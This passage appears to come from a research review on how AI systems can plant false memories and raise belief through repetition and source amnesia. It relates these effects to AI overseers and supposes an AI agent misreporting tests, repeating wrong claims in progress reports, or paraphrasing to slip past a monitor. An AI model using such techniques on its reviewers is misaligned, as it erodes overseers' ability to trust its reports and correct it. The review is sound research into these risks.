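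The researchers then divided the participants at random into four groups. The control group went straight to the memory test. A second group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One of the five was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which waited for each answer and then moved on to the next question. The fourth got them from a generative chatbot, which used a large language model to comment on each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to a police AI.

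The generative chatbot also had instructions to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. When someone said yes to the question about the camera, it told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and praised their attention to detail. Even a participant who said no might have come away believing the robbers had a car, because "no, there was no camera there" doesn't correct that false assumption in the question.

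Everyone took the memory test on the same day and again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that each group remembered as real. The columns on the right show each group's figure minus the control group's.

| Group | Same day | A week later | Above control, same day | Above control, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | | |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
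| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

The 36.4% is an average of 1.82 false details out of five per person, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of users who were misled. The share of people with at least one false memory could be much higher.

On the first day, the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, so asking the questions in a chat window had no detectable effect. The generative chatbot distorted memory significantly more than either, as the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan. The comparison with the scripted chatbot is more useful because both groups thought they were talking to a police AI and answered the same questions. The extra 9.6 points therefore come from the generative chatbot's replies. The evidence for that difference is moderate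 (p = 0.04, with about 50 people in each group), and it concerns a chatbot instructed to flatter. A chatbot that accepted answers without comment would presumably have had about the same effect as the scripted one.

A week later, the generative chatbot group had almost exactly as many false memories as before, a result Chan and colleagues stress. But the control group's number had nearly doubled, so the error attributable to the chatbot fell by more than a third, from 25.6 points to 16.4.

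This has at least two possible explanations. Memory of the video faded, so people in the control group may have started guessing and sometimes guessed false details. The first test may also have misled them, because the researchers could not ask about the robbers' car without mentioning a car. If so, the control group's memories had already been altered by the second test, and 16.4 points underestimates the chatbot's effect. A second control group that took only the later test would have shown whether the first test misled people.

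The generative chatbot also made people more confident in their false memories. On the first day, their confidence averaged 1.02 on the researchers' scale, about twice the control group's 0.475. A week later it was still higher (1.12 against 0.684). The form and the scripted chatbot also raised confidence in false memories on the first day, but after a week their users' confidence did not differ significantly from the control group's. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups at both tests.

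### A chatbot that mixes true and false

In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested a chatbot that mixed false points into an otherwise factual discussion. Each of the 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. After a short unrelated task, they went into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further, one read an honest summary of the article, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the summaries and the chatbots' replies.

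Participants then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article, answering yes, no or unsure. Ten had, and five were false. This is almost a direct test of Pataranutaporn's remark that a deceiver need only convince people they once read something in a newspaper. People who had talked with the misleading chatbot wrongly remembered more of the false points, and correctly remembered fewer of the real ones, than any other group.

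The misleading summary had a much smaller effect. The paper's abstract states that it increased false memories, but *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Sim and her colleagues may have found a large effect because their participants had a day or two to forget the road sign. Participants in this experiment had read the article minutes before and could more easily notice a conflict. Groups of 36 are also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The result therefore doesn't establish that summaries are safe and conversations dangerous, particularly as a discussion may simply keep people occupied with the false points for longer.

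People who received misleading material from the chatbot also remembered less of the real information they had read and were less confident in what they did remember, Pataranutaporn told Flam. Chan and colleagues found no such drop in confidence after the robbery video. This may be because their chatbot told witnesses they were right, which gave them no reason to doubt themselves, whereas a chatbot that contradicts the article might make readers doubt their memories.

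For an overseer, doubt about a correct memory could be as harmful as a false memory. A reviewer who correctly remembers that a test failed, but is no longer sure, will find it easier to accept a record that shows a pass. But nobody in this experiment had to make a decision based on their memory, so it is a guess that lower confidence would lead to worse decisions.

### Altered photographs and invented films

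Altered pictures might distort memory more than words do, since the viewer doesn't need to imagine anything. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images from daily life, news and documentaries. After an unrelated task, one group of 50 saw the original images again. A second group saw versions that an AI tool had edited, for example to add soldiers to a scene, remove signs of climate change or alter a person's appearance. A third group saw short AI-generated videos of the original images, and the fourth saw AI-generated videos of the edited ones.

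People who saw the edited images reported 1.67 times as many false memories of the originals as the control group. Those who saw videos of edited images reported 2.05 times as many, so adding motion raised the number by about 23%. Edits to people produced the most errors, and 45.3% of the memories reported for these items were false in the group that saw videos of edited images. Edits to surroundings produced the largest increase over the control group, with 2.2 times as many false memories.

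Confidence rose much less than the number of errors. People who saw videos of edited images were 1.19 times as confident in their false memories as the control group, while the flattering chatbot produced a roughly twofold difference. The comparison is rough because the tests were different, but it fits the idea that praise makes witnesses more confident, while a picture mainly changes what they think they saw.

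The ratios have the same weakness as the accident study. The control group saw the original images twice, which must have helped them remember, so the ratio of 2.05 combines that benefit with the harm done by the edited images. And because only a few minutes passed between the viewings, some participants probably remembered the edited picture well but forgot which of the two similar pictures they had seen first.

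The researchers distinguish these edits from deepfakes, meaning wholly fabricated video or audio. They suspect that people are more on guard against an obvious fake than against a slight change to something they know. The experiment did not compare the two. Gillian Murphy, who also led the Irish shopping mall and referendum studies, had tested deepfakes a year earlier in *Face/Off* (2023). She and three colleagues told 436 people about film remakes, some of them invented, such as *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. Participants saw deepfake clips of some remakes and read short descriptions of others.

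On average, 49% of participants said they remembered an invented remake, and some remembered it as better than the original film. The deepfakes were no more effective than the written descriptions. As with the invented campaign scandals in Ireland, some participants probably claimed to remember something they had no memory of. But this should inflate the figures for text and video alike, so it does not explain why the expensive deepfakes did no better than a few sentences.

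Text and video could still differ in how much they change people's memory of an original they have seen. A sentence about soldiers in a street leaves the reader to imagine them, while an edited photograph shows the same street with soldiers in it. An experiment in which one group read about a change and another saw the same change in a picture would show whether this difference affects memory.

### What AI adds

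In the relevant comparisons, an AI source had roughly the same effect as a human one. Readers of the accident summary did about equally badly whether they believed a human or an AI had written it. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a recognition test. The false words were emotionally neutral and not especially memorable, yet 77% of them turned up as errors in people's memory, and the robot's influence was comparable to a human's. This looks like the memory conformity that Gabbert and her colleagues found between pairs of witnesses, with a robot in place of one witness.

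That parity is a little surprising. People who know that chatbots make things up evidently did not discount an AI summary the way Dodd and Bradshaw's participants discounted the lawyer's account. Perhaps this is because readers who are told that an AI wrote a text learn that it may contain errors, but not where to look for them.

Any effect that AI added seemed to come from its responding to people. The generative chatbot misled people more than the script did, and the misleading discussion misled them more than the misleading summary. A human interviewer could also agree with every answer and build on it, and might do it better. Neither experiment included one, so they show that a responsive source misleads people more than an unresponsive one, but not whether a chatbot misleads them more than a person would.

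The stronger case for concern is that AI can alter memories with less human labor. The shopping mall studies took weeks of an interviewer's attention, whereas the robbery interviews took 10 to 20 minutes and needed no staff. *Synthetic Human Memories* argues that earlier work on false photographs was limited in scale because somebody had to edit the pictures by hand and win the participants' trust, and that AI can now automate both. This is plausible, but it only concerns how many people AI could reach. The chatbots changed how people remembered details of a stranger's robbery and of a news article, and it does not follow that they could give people false childhood memories as easily.

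The experiments also produced conflicting results about who is most susceptible. In the robbery study, people who had used chatbots less formed more false memories, but so did people who knew more about AI technology and people who were more interested in crime investigations. In the image study, age made a small difference, and the researchers detected no effect of scepticism, education or familiarity with AI filters. Sim and her colleagues found no significant link between susceptibility and either trust in AI or how often people used chatbots. Patterns that appear in one sample but not the next are often due to chance, and there is currently no good basis for choosing overseers who would resist AI misinformation.

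Much of this evidence comes from one group. MIT Media Lab presents the robbery, article and image experiments as a single project, and Loftus is a co-author of all three. Sim's team and Spearing's team worked independently of that group, and both found that a false written account distorts memory. Neither repeated the conversation or image experiments, so their results do little to confirm that a responsive chatbot or a moving picture makes the effect larger. News coverage can also make one experiment look like two. IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (October 2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article, describes an experiment with 24 photographs and 200 people. Those numbers match the earlier MIT study, so this is almost certainly the same experiment rather than a successful replication.

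### Delay, expertise and stakes

The longest delay in these experiments between the false information and the last test was one week, in the robbery study. In the accident study, people read the summary and took the test in the same session, so the results show that they accepted the false sign, but not whether they would still remember it later. The only evidence on delays of months comes from older research that didn't involve AI.

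The participants were also mostly paid volunteers who watched or read something unrelated to their lives. A safety reviewer who reads a summary of their own work knows the subject, may have taken part in the events and can often look things up. Their expertise should help them notice when the summary conflicts with what they remember. But a reviewer who checks dozens of similar test runs in a week may remember any one of them less well than a volunteer remembers a single car crash.

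Participants in the AI experiments also lost little by being wrong. When Wiechert and colleagues let people bet on their answers, the misinformation effect shrank, and the effects in the AI experiments might shrink too. An experiment closer to real oversight would let participants spend a little time reopening the original record, and measure how many do. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by studying how people choose to engage with GPT when they write down what they remember of a robbery video.

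Pattie Maes, who worked on all three MIT experiments, also leads a group that builds AI memory aids. Two of its systems, Memoro and MemPal, record parts of a person's day so that the person can later ask what someone said or where they left their keys. IT之家 reports that early tests with older people went well. But a person with dementia who asks such a device what happened yesterday may have no memory of their own to check the answer against. The experiments so far have tested people who had their own memories of the events.

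In all of these experiments, people decided what the AI system should get wrong or told it to mislead. Sim and her colleagues planted the wrong sign, Chan and colleagues wrote the leading questions, and the misleading chatbot was instructed to mix falsehoods with facts. The results apply directly to people who use AI to deceive, because they would give similar instructions. The results also show that a misaligned model could change what people remember if it produced the same kind of output. But none of the experiments tested whether a model would do this to pursue its own aims, or whether it could work out which detail an overseer was about to forget.

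## The truth effect: how repetition raises belief

The misinformation effect changes people's memory of an event they witnessed. Repetition can also make people believe a claim about something they have no memory of. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked college students to rate how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as the claim that the capybara (a rodent) is the largest marsupial.

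The students returned for two more sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other 40 on each list were new. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, although nobody had given the students any evidence for them. Ratings of the new statements stayed the same, so the students hadn't just become more trusting overall. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements as well as true ones.

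Later researchers have measured the effect either by comparing a statement's first rating with its second or by comparing repeated statements with new ones in the same session. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations with the first method and about 0.5 with the second.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result, which suggests that researchers left some failures unpublished. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, Ye and colleagues estimated the average effect of repetition at 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen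 repeated statement would have a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

The effect is modest, but it appears in many settings. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite studies that found it for advertising, political opinions and rumours, and Ye and colleagues cite others that found it in people aged 5 to 80. It persists when researchers pay people to be accurate, whereas the misinformation effect shrank when people could bet on their answers. But someone who shows a large truth effect in one test often doesn't show a large one in the next, so it would be hard to pick out overseers who resist it.

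### Why repeated claims seem true

The most common explanation for the truth effect is fluency, the ease with which people read and understand a repeated statement. If this is right, other ways of making a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer. In some experiments, people did give higher truth ratings to statements in a readable typeface or in speech that was easy to follow. However, *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) notes that other changes, such as stronger visual contrast, have produced mixed results. When researchers taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, the effect reversed, which is the best evidence that people learn to link ease with truth.

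A second explanation is that people believe a claim more because it feels familiar. If so, merely thinking they have seen a statement before should make people find it more credible, and there is some evidence that it does. But the effect also occurs for statements they can't recall having seen.

Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory explains the truth effect through links between ideas in memory. Most people connect "student" with "teacher", but not "sailor" with "secretary". Reading a statement that connects two unrelated ideas creates or strengthens a link between them, and the statement later seems truer because its parts fit together. The theory predicts that a paraphrase raises belief about as much as an exact repetition, provided it connects the ideas in the same way. A sentence that uses the same words to say something incompatible should not become more believable.

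These explanations may describe different parts of the same process. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, suggest that stronger links in memory make a statement easier to process. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used response times to separate the stages of a judgement. People read repeated statements faster, leaned towards answering "true" and gathered evidence for that answer more quickly.

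Trusting repeated claims may also be sensible. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that doing so makes beliefs more accurate when a source is usually but not always right. One reason is that honest mistakes rarely recur in the same form, so a claim that a reliable source makes twice is more likely to be true than one it makes once. This reasoning fails when a source repeats its errors. An AI system that misreads a test result may put the same mistake in every later report, in which case repetition is not evidence that the claim is true.

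### Why knowing the answer may not protect people

Repetition can make a claim seem truer even to people who know enough to reject it, though psychologists long assumed that it affects only claims people know nothing about. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* by including statements that contradicted common knowledge. In their first experiment, reading that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots made people later rate the claim as truer, even if they could correctly name the kilt when asked.

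In the second experiment, about 40 students judged 176 statements true or false, half about well-known facts and half about obscure ones. Fazio and colleagues used the answers to compare two models of how people judge a statement. Both models have three parameters, which are the probabilities that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge (*K*), relies on fluency and answers "true" (*F*), and guesses "true" when they have nothing else to go on (*G*).

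In the knowledge-first model, people rely on fluency only if they can't retrieve the answer. The probability that they call a false statement true is

(1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*].

In the fluency-first model, people consult their knowledge only if they haven't already relied on fluency, and the probability is

*F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*.

Suppose people can retrieve the answer 80% of the time, and half of their guesses are "true". They never rely on fluency for new statements, but they do 20% of the time for repeated ones. Both models predict that people will call 10% of new false statements true. For repeated false statements, the knowledge-first model predicts 12%, while the fluency-first model predicts 28%. If people know nothing about the subject, both models predict that repetition will raise the share of statements they call true from 50% to 60%. Researchers can therefore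 distinguish the two models only by testing statements that people know to be false.

The fluency-first model fitted the students' answers better. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Brashier, Fazio and colleagues call this knowledge neglect, which means people have the right answer in memory but don't use it.

Recent work has made this conclusion less certain. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) points out that knowledge may be easier to use on true statements than on false ones. A true statement matches what is in memory, but to reject a false one, a person has to retrieve the fact and notice the conflict. When the researchers allowed for this difference, both models explained the older data about equally well. Their two new experiments with 324 people, which included statements that people strongly knew to be false, favoured the knowledge-first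 model. Three experiments by Schmidt and Heck supported the idea that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false, but could not rule out the knowledge-first model if knowledge differs between true and false statements.

Firm knowledge therefore probably protects people more than the 2015 paper's title suggests, while partial knowledge gives less protection. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports an effect among people who had reason to reject the claims. An overseer is unlikely to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, however often an AI system repeats it. But much of what overseers read is about things they know only vaguely, such as whether someone checked a particular component last month.

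### Each repetition adds less

Hassan and Barber measured how belief grows with the number of repetitions. They showed people obscure but true statements and asked how interesting each one was. A week later, the participants rated the truth of those statements and some new ones on a six-point scale. The final samples were small, with 51 people in the first experiment and 57 in the second. The table gives the average ratings.

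| Times shown a week earlier | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

A logarithmic curve fitted these ratings better than a straight line. Its equation is

rating = *a* + *b* ln(*n*),

where *n* is the number of times a person has encountered the statement, including the time they rate it. A new statement has *n* = 1, and since ln(1) = 0, its rating is *a*. A second encounter raises the rating by *b* ln(2) − *b* ln(1), or *b* ln(2). Going from 8 encounters to 16 raises it by *b* ln(16) − *b* ln(8), which is also *b* ln(2). In other words, it takes eight more encounters to add as much as the second one did.

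Fitting the curve to the averages gives a *b* of about 0.34 for the first experiment and 0.33 for the second, so each doubling adds a little under a quarter of a point. The fit is only rough. In the second experiment, the first exposure added 0.62 points, more than twice what the curve predicts. Going from 9 exposures to 27 added only 0.09 points, an increase that was not statistically significant, while the curve predicts 0.34.

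Repetition can also backfire if people notice it and suspect a motive. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The interview said one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and see the interview as an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their ratings of the claim.

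### How quickly the effect fades

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested the same people over a month. Participants in the United Kingdom first sorted 64 obscure statements by topic. They then rated some of these alongside new statements immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Each old statement appeared in only one of the four tests, so nobody saw it a third time. The analysis included 567 people.

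On a seven-point scale, repeated statements were rated 0.68 points truer than new ones on the immediate test. The difference was 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The effect shrank by more than 40% in a day and about 80% in a month, but remained statistically significant.

Repetition had its largest effect on the immediate test, when it should have been most obvious. This counts against the idea that the truth effect grows as people forget where they read a claim and credit it to a better source. It also challenges the view that people discount fluency when they can tell where it came from. The next section covers source amnesia in other experiments, where forgetting the source may matter more than it did for these trivia statements.

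The reviews that pool many studies don't show the same decline. Dechêne and colleagues found no link between delay and the size of the effect, and Ye and colleagues found no consistent one. But these reviews compare different experiments, with different people and materials, so Henderson and colleagues provide better evidence that the effect fades. The rate probably varies. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, a single exposure still added 0.5 to 0.6 points after a week, about twice what Henderson and colleagues found, even though their rating scale was shorter than Henderson's.

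### Limits of the effect

Repetition is less reliable at raising belief in very implausible claims. One experiment found that it even raised the truth rating of the statement that the earth is a perfect square, but Ye and colleagues note that other studies of extremely implausible claims found no reliable effect. They also cite a study in which repetition did not reliably raise belief in headlines written as questions. News headlines showed an average effect of only 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 for ordinary statements, possibly because the look of a social media post makes readers more cautious.

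The effect depends more on what people do when they first read a claim. It averaged 0.47 when they only read the statements and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one was. When they judged whether each statement was true, it was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* likewise found no effect when people focused on accuracy, whether they had seen many advertisements or few.

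This protection seems to be brief. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it disappeared after about two days. That would explain why Hasher and colleagues found an effect even though their students judged the truth of every statement at every session, since the sessions were two weeks apart. A reviewer who checks an AI system's claims carefully on Monday may therefore be less protected when one of those claims comes up again the following week. A later section considers whether warnings about accuracy work any better.

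Researchers also disagree about whether higher truth ratings reflect belief. If repetition only creates a feeling of ease when someone asks whether a claim is true, it may not influence a person who never asks. If repetition creates a belief, the person might draw further conclusions from that belief. *Illusory implications* concludes that incidental exposure to an idea can create real beliefs, but most experiments measure only truth ratings.

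Ratings are also an imperfect guide to what people do. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people deliberately shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false. Older adults are better than younger ones at recognising false information, yet more inclined to share it. People can therefore act on a claim without believing it, and presumably belief doesn't always lead to action.

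Evidence from outside the laboratory is hard to interpret. Hassan and Barber cite a study of viewers of two Fox News programmes early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Tucker Carlson warned about the virus from early February 2020, while Sean Hannity played it down until mid-March. Greater viewership of Hannity relative to Carlson was associated with more cases and deaths. Hannity's viewers heard his message repeatedly, but they also heard arguments for it from a presenter they trusted, so the study can't show how much of the difference repetition caused.

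Henderson and colleagues ask what a shift of 0.14 points on a seven-point scale means in practice, and nobody yet has a good answer. A shift that small would rarely change the mind of someone with a firm opinion. It might matter if a reviewer is undecided about a release, or if many people each become slightly surer of the same false claim.

### What an AI source could change

None of these experiments with people used an AI system as the source, so the effects of AI have to be inferred. That inference is reasonable because the truth effect appears with many kinds of source, including some that participants knew to be unreliable. But this doesn't show that AI would make the effect larger.

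AI makes text easy to produce, so people could encounter the same claim far more often. Hassan and Barber's results suggest that further repetition would add little to belief after the first few encounters. A deceiver would benefit mainly from being able to spread more claims to more people. An assistant that someone uses every day might also keep a claim familiar by mentioning it again before the effect fades, but Henderson and colleagues tested only a single earlier exposure, so their results don't show whether such reminders would work.

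A language model also rarely repeats itself word for word. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.63 for paraphrased statements, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition. The difference was not significant, and only 16 of the 366 results came from paraphrases. These results suggest that paraphrasing doesn't remove the effect, but they don't show that it strengthens it. The experiments also didn't test paraphrases that an AI system had written to influence someone. A monitor that counts only exact repetitions would miss such paraphrases.

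AI could also present the same claim through several apparently independent speakers. This might avoid the distrust that Koch and Zerback found when one speaker kept repeating a point, but their experiment didn't test it. Readers might also believe the claim because several sources seem to agree, so an experiment would have to separate this response to false evidence from influence through memory. It could show all participants the same claim the same number of times, some from one speaker and others from several, and ask them immediately and again later how true the claim is and how many sources they think support it. A later section considers how coordinated AI accounts might exploit this.

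Overseers are most likely to encounter the truth effect in routine progress reports. For example, an AI agent might write in its first report that it has tested a component, then repeat the sentence in each later one. The reviewer reads these reports to find out what work remains, not to judge whether each sentence is true, and the effect is larger when people read this way. If the claim was wrong, the reviewer may become more confident in it even though no one tried to deceive them. The experiments make this plausible, but they used trivia and headlines rather than reports on people's own work.

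### Simulated participants

Testing these possibilities on people takes time, so some researchers use language models to simulate social media users. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, September 2026) tested whether such simulated users show the truth effect. The study used four small models: Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano.

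Each simulated user scrolled through five feeds of four posts and chose whether to comment on, reshare or ignore each post. One statement appeared in all five feeds. In separate runs, the model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The last three ratings served as a check, because a general liking for familiar things (the mere exposure effect) would raise them too. The study used 100 statements and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much repetition changed each rating.

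| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only in Gemma did repetition have a substantial effect that was largest for truth ratings. Qwen's ratings rose on every measure, but most for importance, which looks more like the mere-exposure effect. Llama rated repeated statements slightly higher for truth but lower on every other measure. Repetition did not significantly change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. An earlier study found a clear truth effect in an older OpenAI model, but that result evidently doesn't apply to all models.

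A researcher who simulated a misinformation campaign could therefore conclude that repetition works well or not at all, depending on the model. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Gemma behaves most like people of the four models. But researchers need experiments on people to know which model comes closest, and a model that matches people on trivia may not match them on progress reports or political claims.

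The other posts in the feed accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the differences between the statements. Identical runs gave almost the same answers, even on settings meant to make the models' output more varied. Thousands of simulated users may therefore be closer to one participant answering thousands of times than to a varied population.

A more basic problem for research on memory is that the models rated the statements in the same session in which they read them. The earlier posts were still in their input, so they didn't have to remember anything. This kind of simulation can't show what a person will believe a month later, when the claim still seems familiar but they no longer remember reading it.

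## Source amnesia: keeping a claim and forgetting where it came from

A reader can discount a claim from an unreliable source only while they remember where the claim came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives an influential account of how people identify the origins of their memories. In this account, a memory carries no label recording its origin, so people have to infer it from the memory's qualities.

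Memories of things a person saw or heard usually contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place than memories of things they imagined. Memories of a person's own ideas often keep some trace of the effort of thinking them up. People also use plausibility to judge where a memory came from. Someone who half remembers a story about an alien invasion will probably assume they read it in a tabloid, even if it was in a news magazine's film review. These judgements are usually quick and correct, but they fail when the details have faded or when two sources leave similar traces. Encyclopedia.com's *Source Monitoring* gives the example of a person deciding whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it.

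AI systems give people few details to help them remember where a claim came from. An assistant answers questions about medicine, work and holidays in the same window and in much the same style, so memories of its answers are hard to tell apart. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) add in *The AI Memory Gap* that writing tools put their suggestions straight into the user's own document, where they look like the rest of the text.

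In source amnesia, people remember a claim but not its source, like someone who knows that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection but not who told them. In source confusion, they attribute what they remember to the wrong source. *The more “mental miles” traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility* (Buchli, 2026) describes a railway ticket agent who was robbed at work and later picked a sailor out of a police line-up. The sailor had been elsewhere that night, but he had bought tickets from the agent several times, and the agent mistook his familiar face for the robber's. In cryptomnesia, people mistake someone else's idea for their own. In 1976 a judge ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord".

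Source amnesia may do the least harm of the three, because a person who can't say where they heard something has a reason to be careful. The ticket agent thought he knew exactly where he had seen the sailor, so he had no reason to doubt his memory.

### Names that became famous overnight

In 1989 the psychologist Larry Jacoby and his colleagues asked people to read aloud a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, that belonged to nobody famous. The participants then tried to pick out the famous people from a longer list that mixed these names with new ones and those of real celebrities. People tested immediately mistook about 12% of the names they had read aloud for famous ones, compared with 16% for people tested a day later. The names still felt familiar, but some people had forgotten why and attributed the feeling to fame.

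Four percentage points is a small change, but a later experiment by Jacoby, Vera Woloshyn and Colleen Kelley shows the process more clearly. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) describes the experiment. Participants read 40 names, either with full attention or while listening for a particular digit in a stream of spoken numbers. The researchers then told everyone that none of those names was famous. People who had paid full attention were less likely to call these names famous than names they had never seen, because they remembered reading them on the list. Distracted people were more likely to call them famous, because they could not recall where they had read them.

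Forgetting the source helps to explain why false fame grew over a day, while the truth effect shrank over a month in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues. Jacoby's participants could rule out a name if they remembered it from the list, and they lost that protection when they forgot. People who read obscure trivia had no reason to distrust its source, so forgetting the source removed no such protection. Source amnesia should therefore matter most when the source gave people a reason to doubt the claim.

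People can forget where they learned a name in less than a day. Buchli had 138 students learn 24 non-famous names, then spend 90 seconds on one of three tasks before learning a list of famous names. Some read a textbook aloud, some imagined walking through their current home and drew its layout, and some did the same for their parents' home. Students who had read the textbook later called 22% of the names from the first list famous, compared with 42% of those who had pictured their own home and 51% of those who had pictured their parents'. All three groups called about 19% of new names famous. A second experiment, in which students described a holiday in the United States or abroad, gave similar results.

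Buchli proposes that the thoughts a person has while learning something become cues for remembering it, and that daydreaming replaces those thoughts with others. The large difference between daydreaming and reading supports this. She also claims that daydreams about more distant places impair memory more, but this is less certain because the gap was only nine points in each experiment and individual scores varied widely.

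Overseers change context all day as they move between projects, meetings and messages, so they may lose track of sources in the same way. In an earlier study that Buchli cites, the false fame effect disappeared when participants first recalled what they had thought and felt while learning the original names. Jacoby also found that people made far fewer errors when he asked them where they knew each name from.

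### The sleeper effect

Forgetting a source might also revive a message that people had rejected. During the Second World War, a team led by the psychologist Carl Hovland showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. Nine weeks later, the soldiers' opinions differed more from those of soldiers who hadn't seen the film than they had after five days. Hovland called this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. He suggested that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of who made it, then forgotten that objection but remembered the content.

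Hovland and Walter Weiss tested the idea in 1951 with articles on four subjects: atomic submarines, antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Participants read articles attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. At first, the trustworthy sources persuaded people more. Over the following weeks their advantage faded, while agreement with the untrustworthy sources held steady or rose slightly. But participants could still name the sources when asked. Hovland and Weiss therefore concluded that a message from an untrustworthy source can regain influence if it comes to mind without the source, even when people still remember the source if asked.

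Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. A 1973 review advised psychologists to assume the effect didn't exist because it was so unreliable, and Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald reached a similar conclusion a year later. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, calculate that even in the 1951 results, agreement with the untrustworthy sources rose by only 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations on the four subjects, and each increase was small enough to be due to chance.

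Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets, in which the first delayed test came an average of 18 days after the message. Among people who had a reason to distrust the message, agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations. It rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average distrusted messages did not gain influence over time. They did keep their influence better than messages from credible sources, whose influence fell by 0.21.

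A real increase of about 0.25 appeared only when the message was persuasive in itself and the information discrediting it was strong enough to cancel its effect at first. People had to learn this information after the message. They also had to be able and motivated to think about the message, because it concerned them, they knew the subject or they had received the message more than once.

These conditions describe some overseers well. A safety reviewer might read a well-argued case for releasing a new model, written by an AI, and learn the next day that the AI had misreported its own tests. The reviewer rejects the document. Weeks later, they may remember its arguments better than their reason for rejecting them. Their expertise makes this more likely, because it led them to think hard about the arguments. This meets the definition of influence through memory, since the reviewer did not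 accept the argument when they had all the facts.

The evidence that forgetting causes the sleeper effect is limited. Only 11 of the 72 data sets recorded how many people could recall the discrediting information at the delayed test. The effect was larger where fewer people could recall it, as Hovland predicted. However, in ten of the 11, fewer than 10% of people recalled it, so the comparison depends heavily on the remaining one, in which 36% did.

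### Who had the idea?

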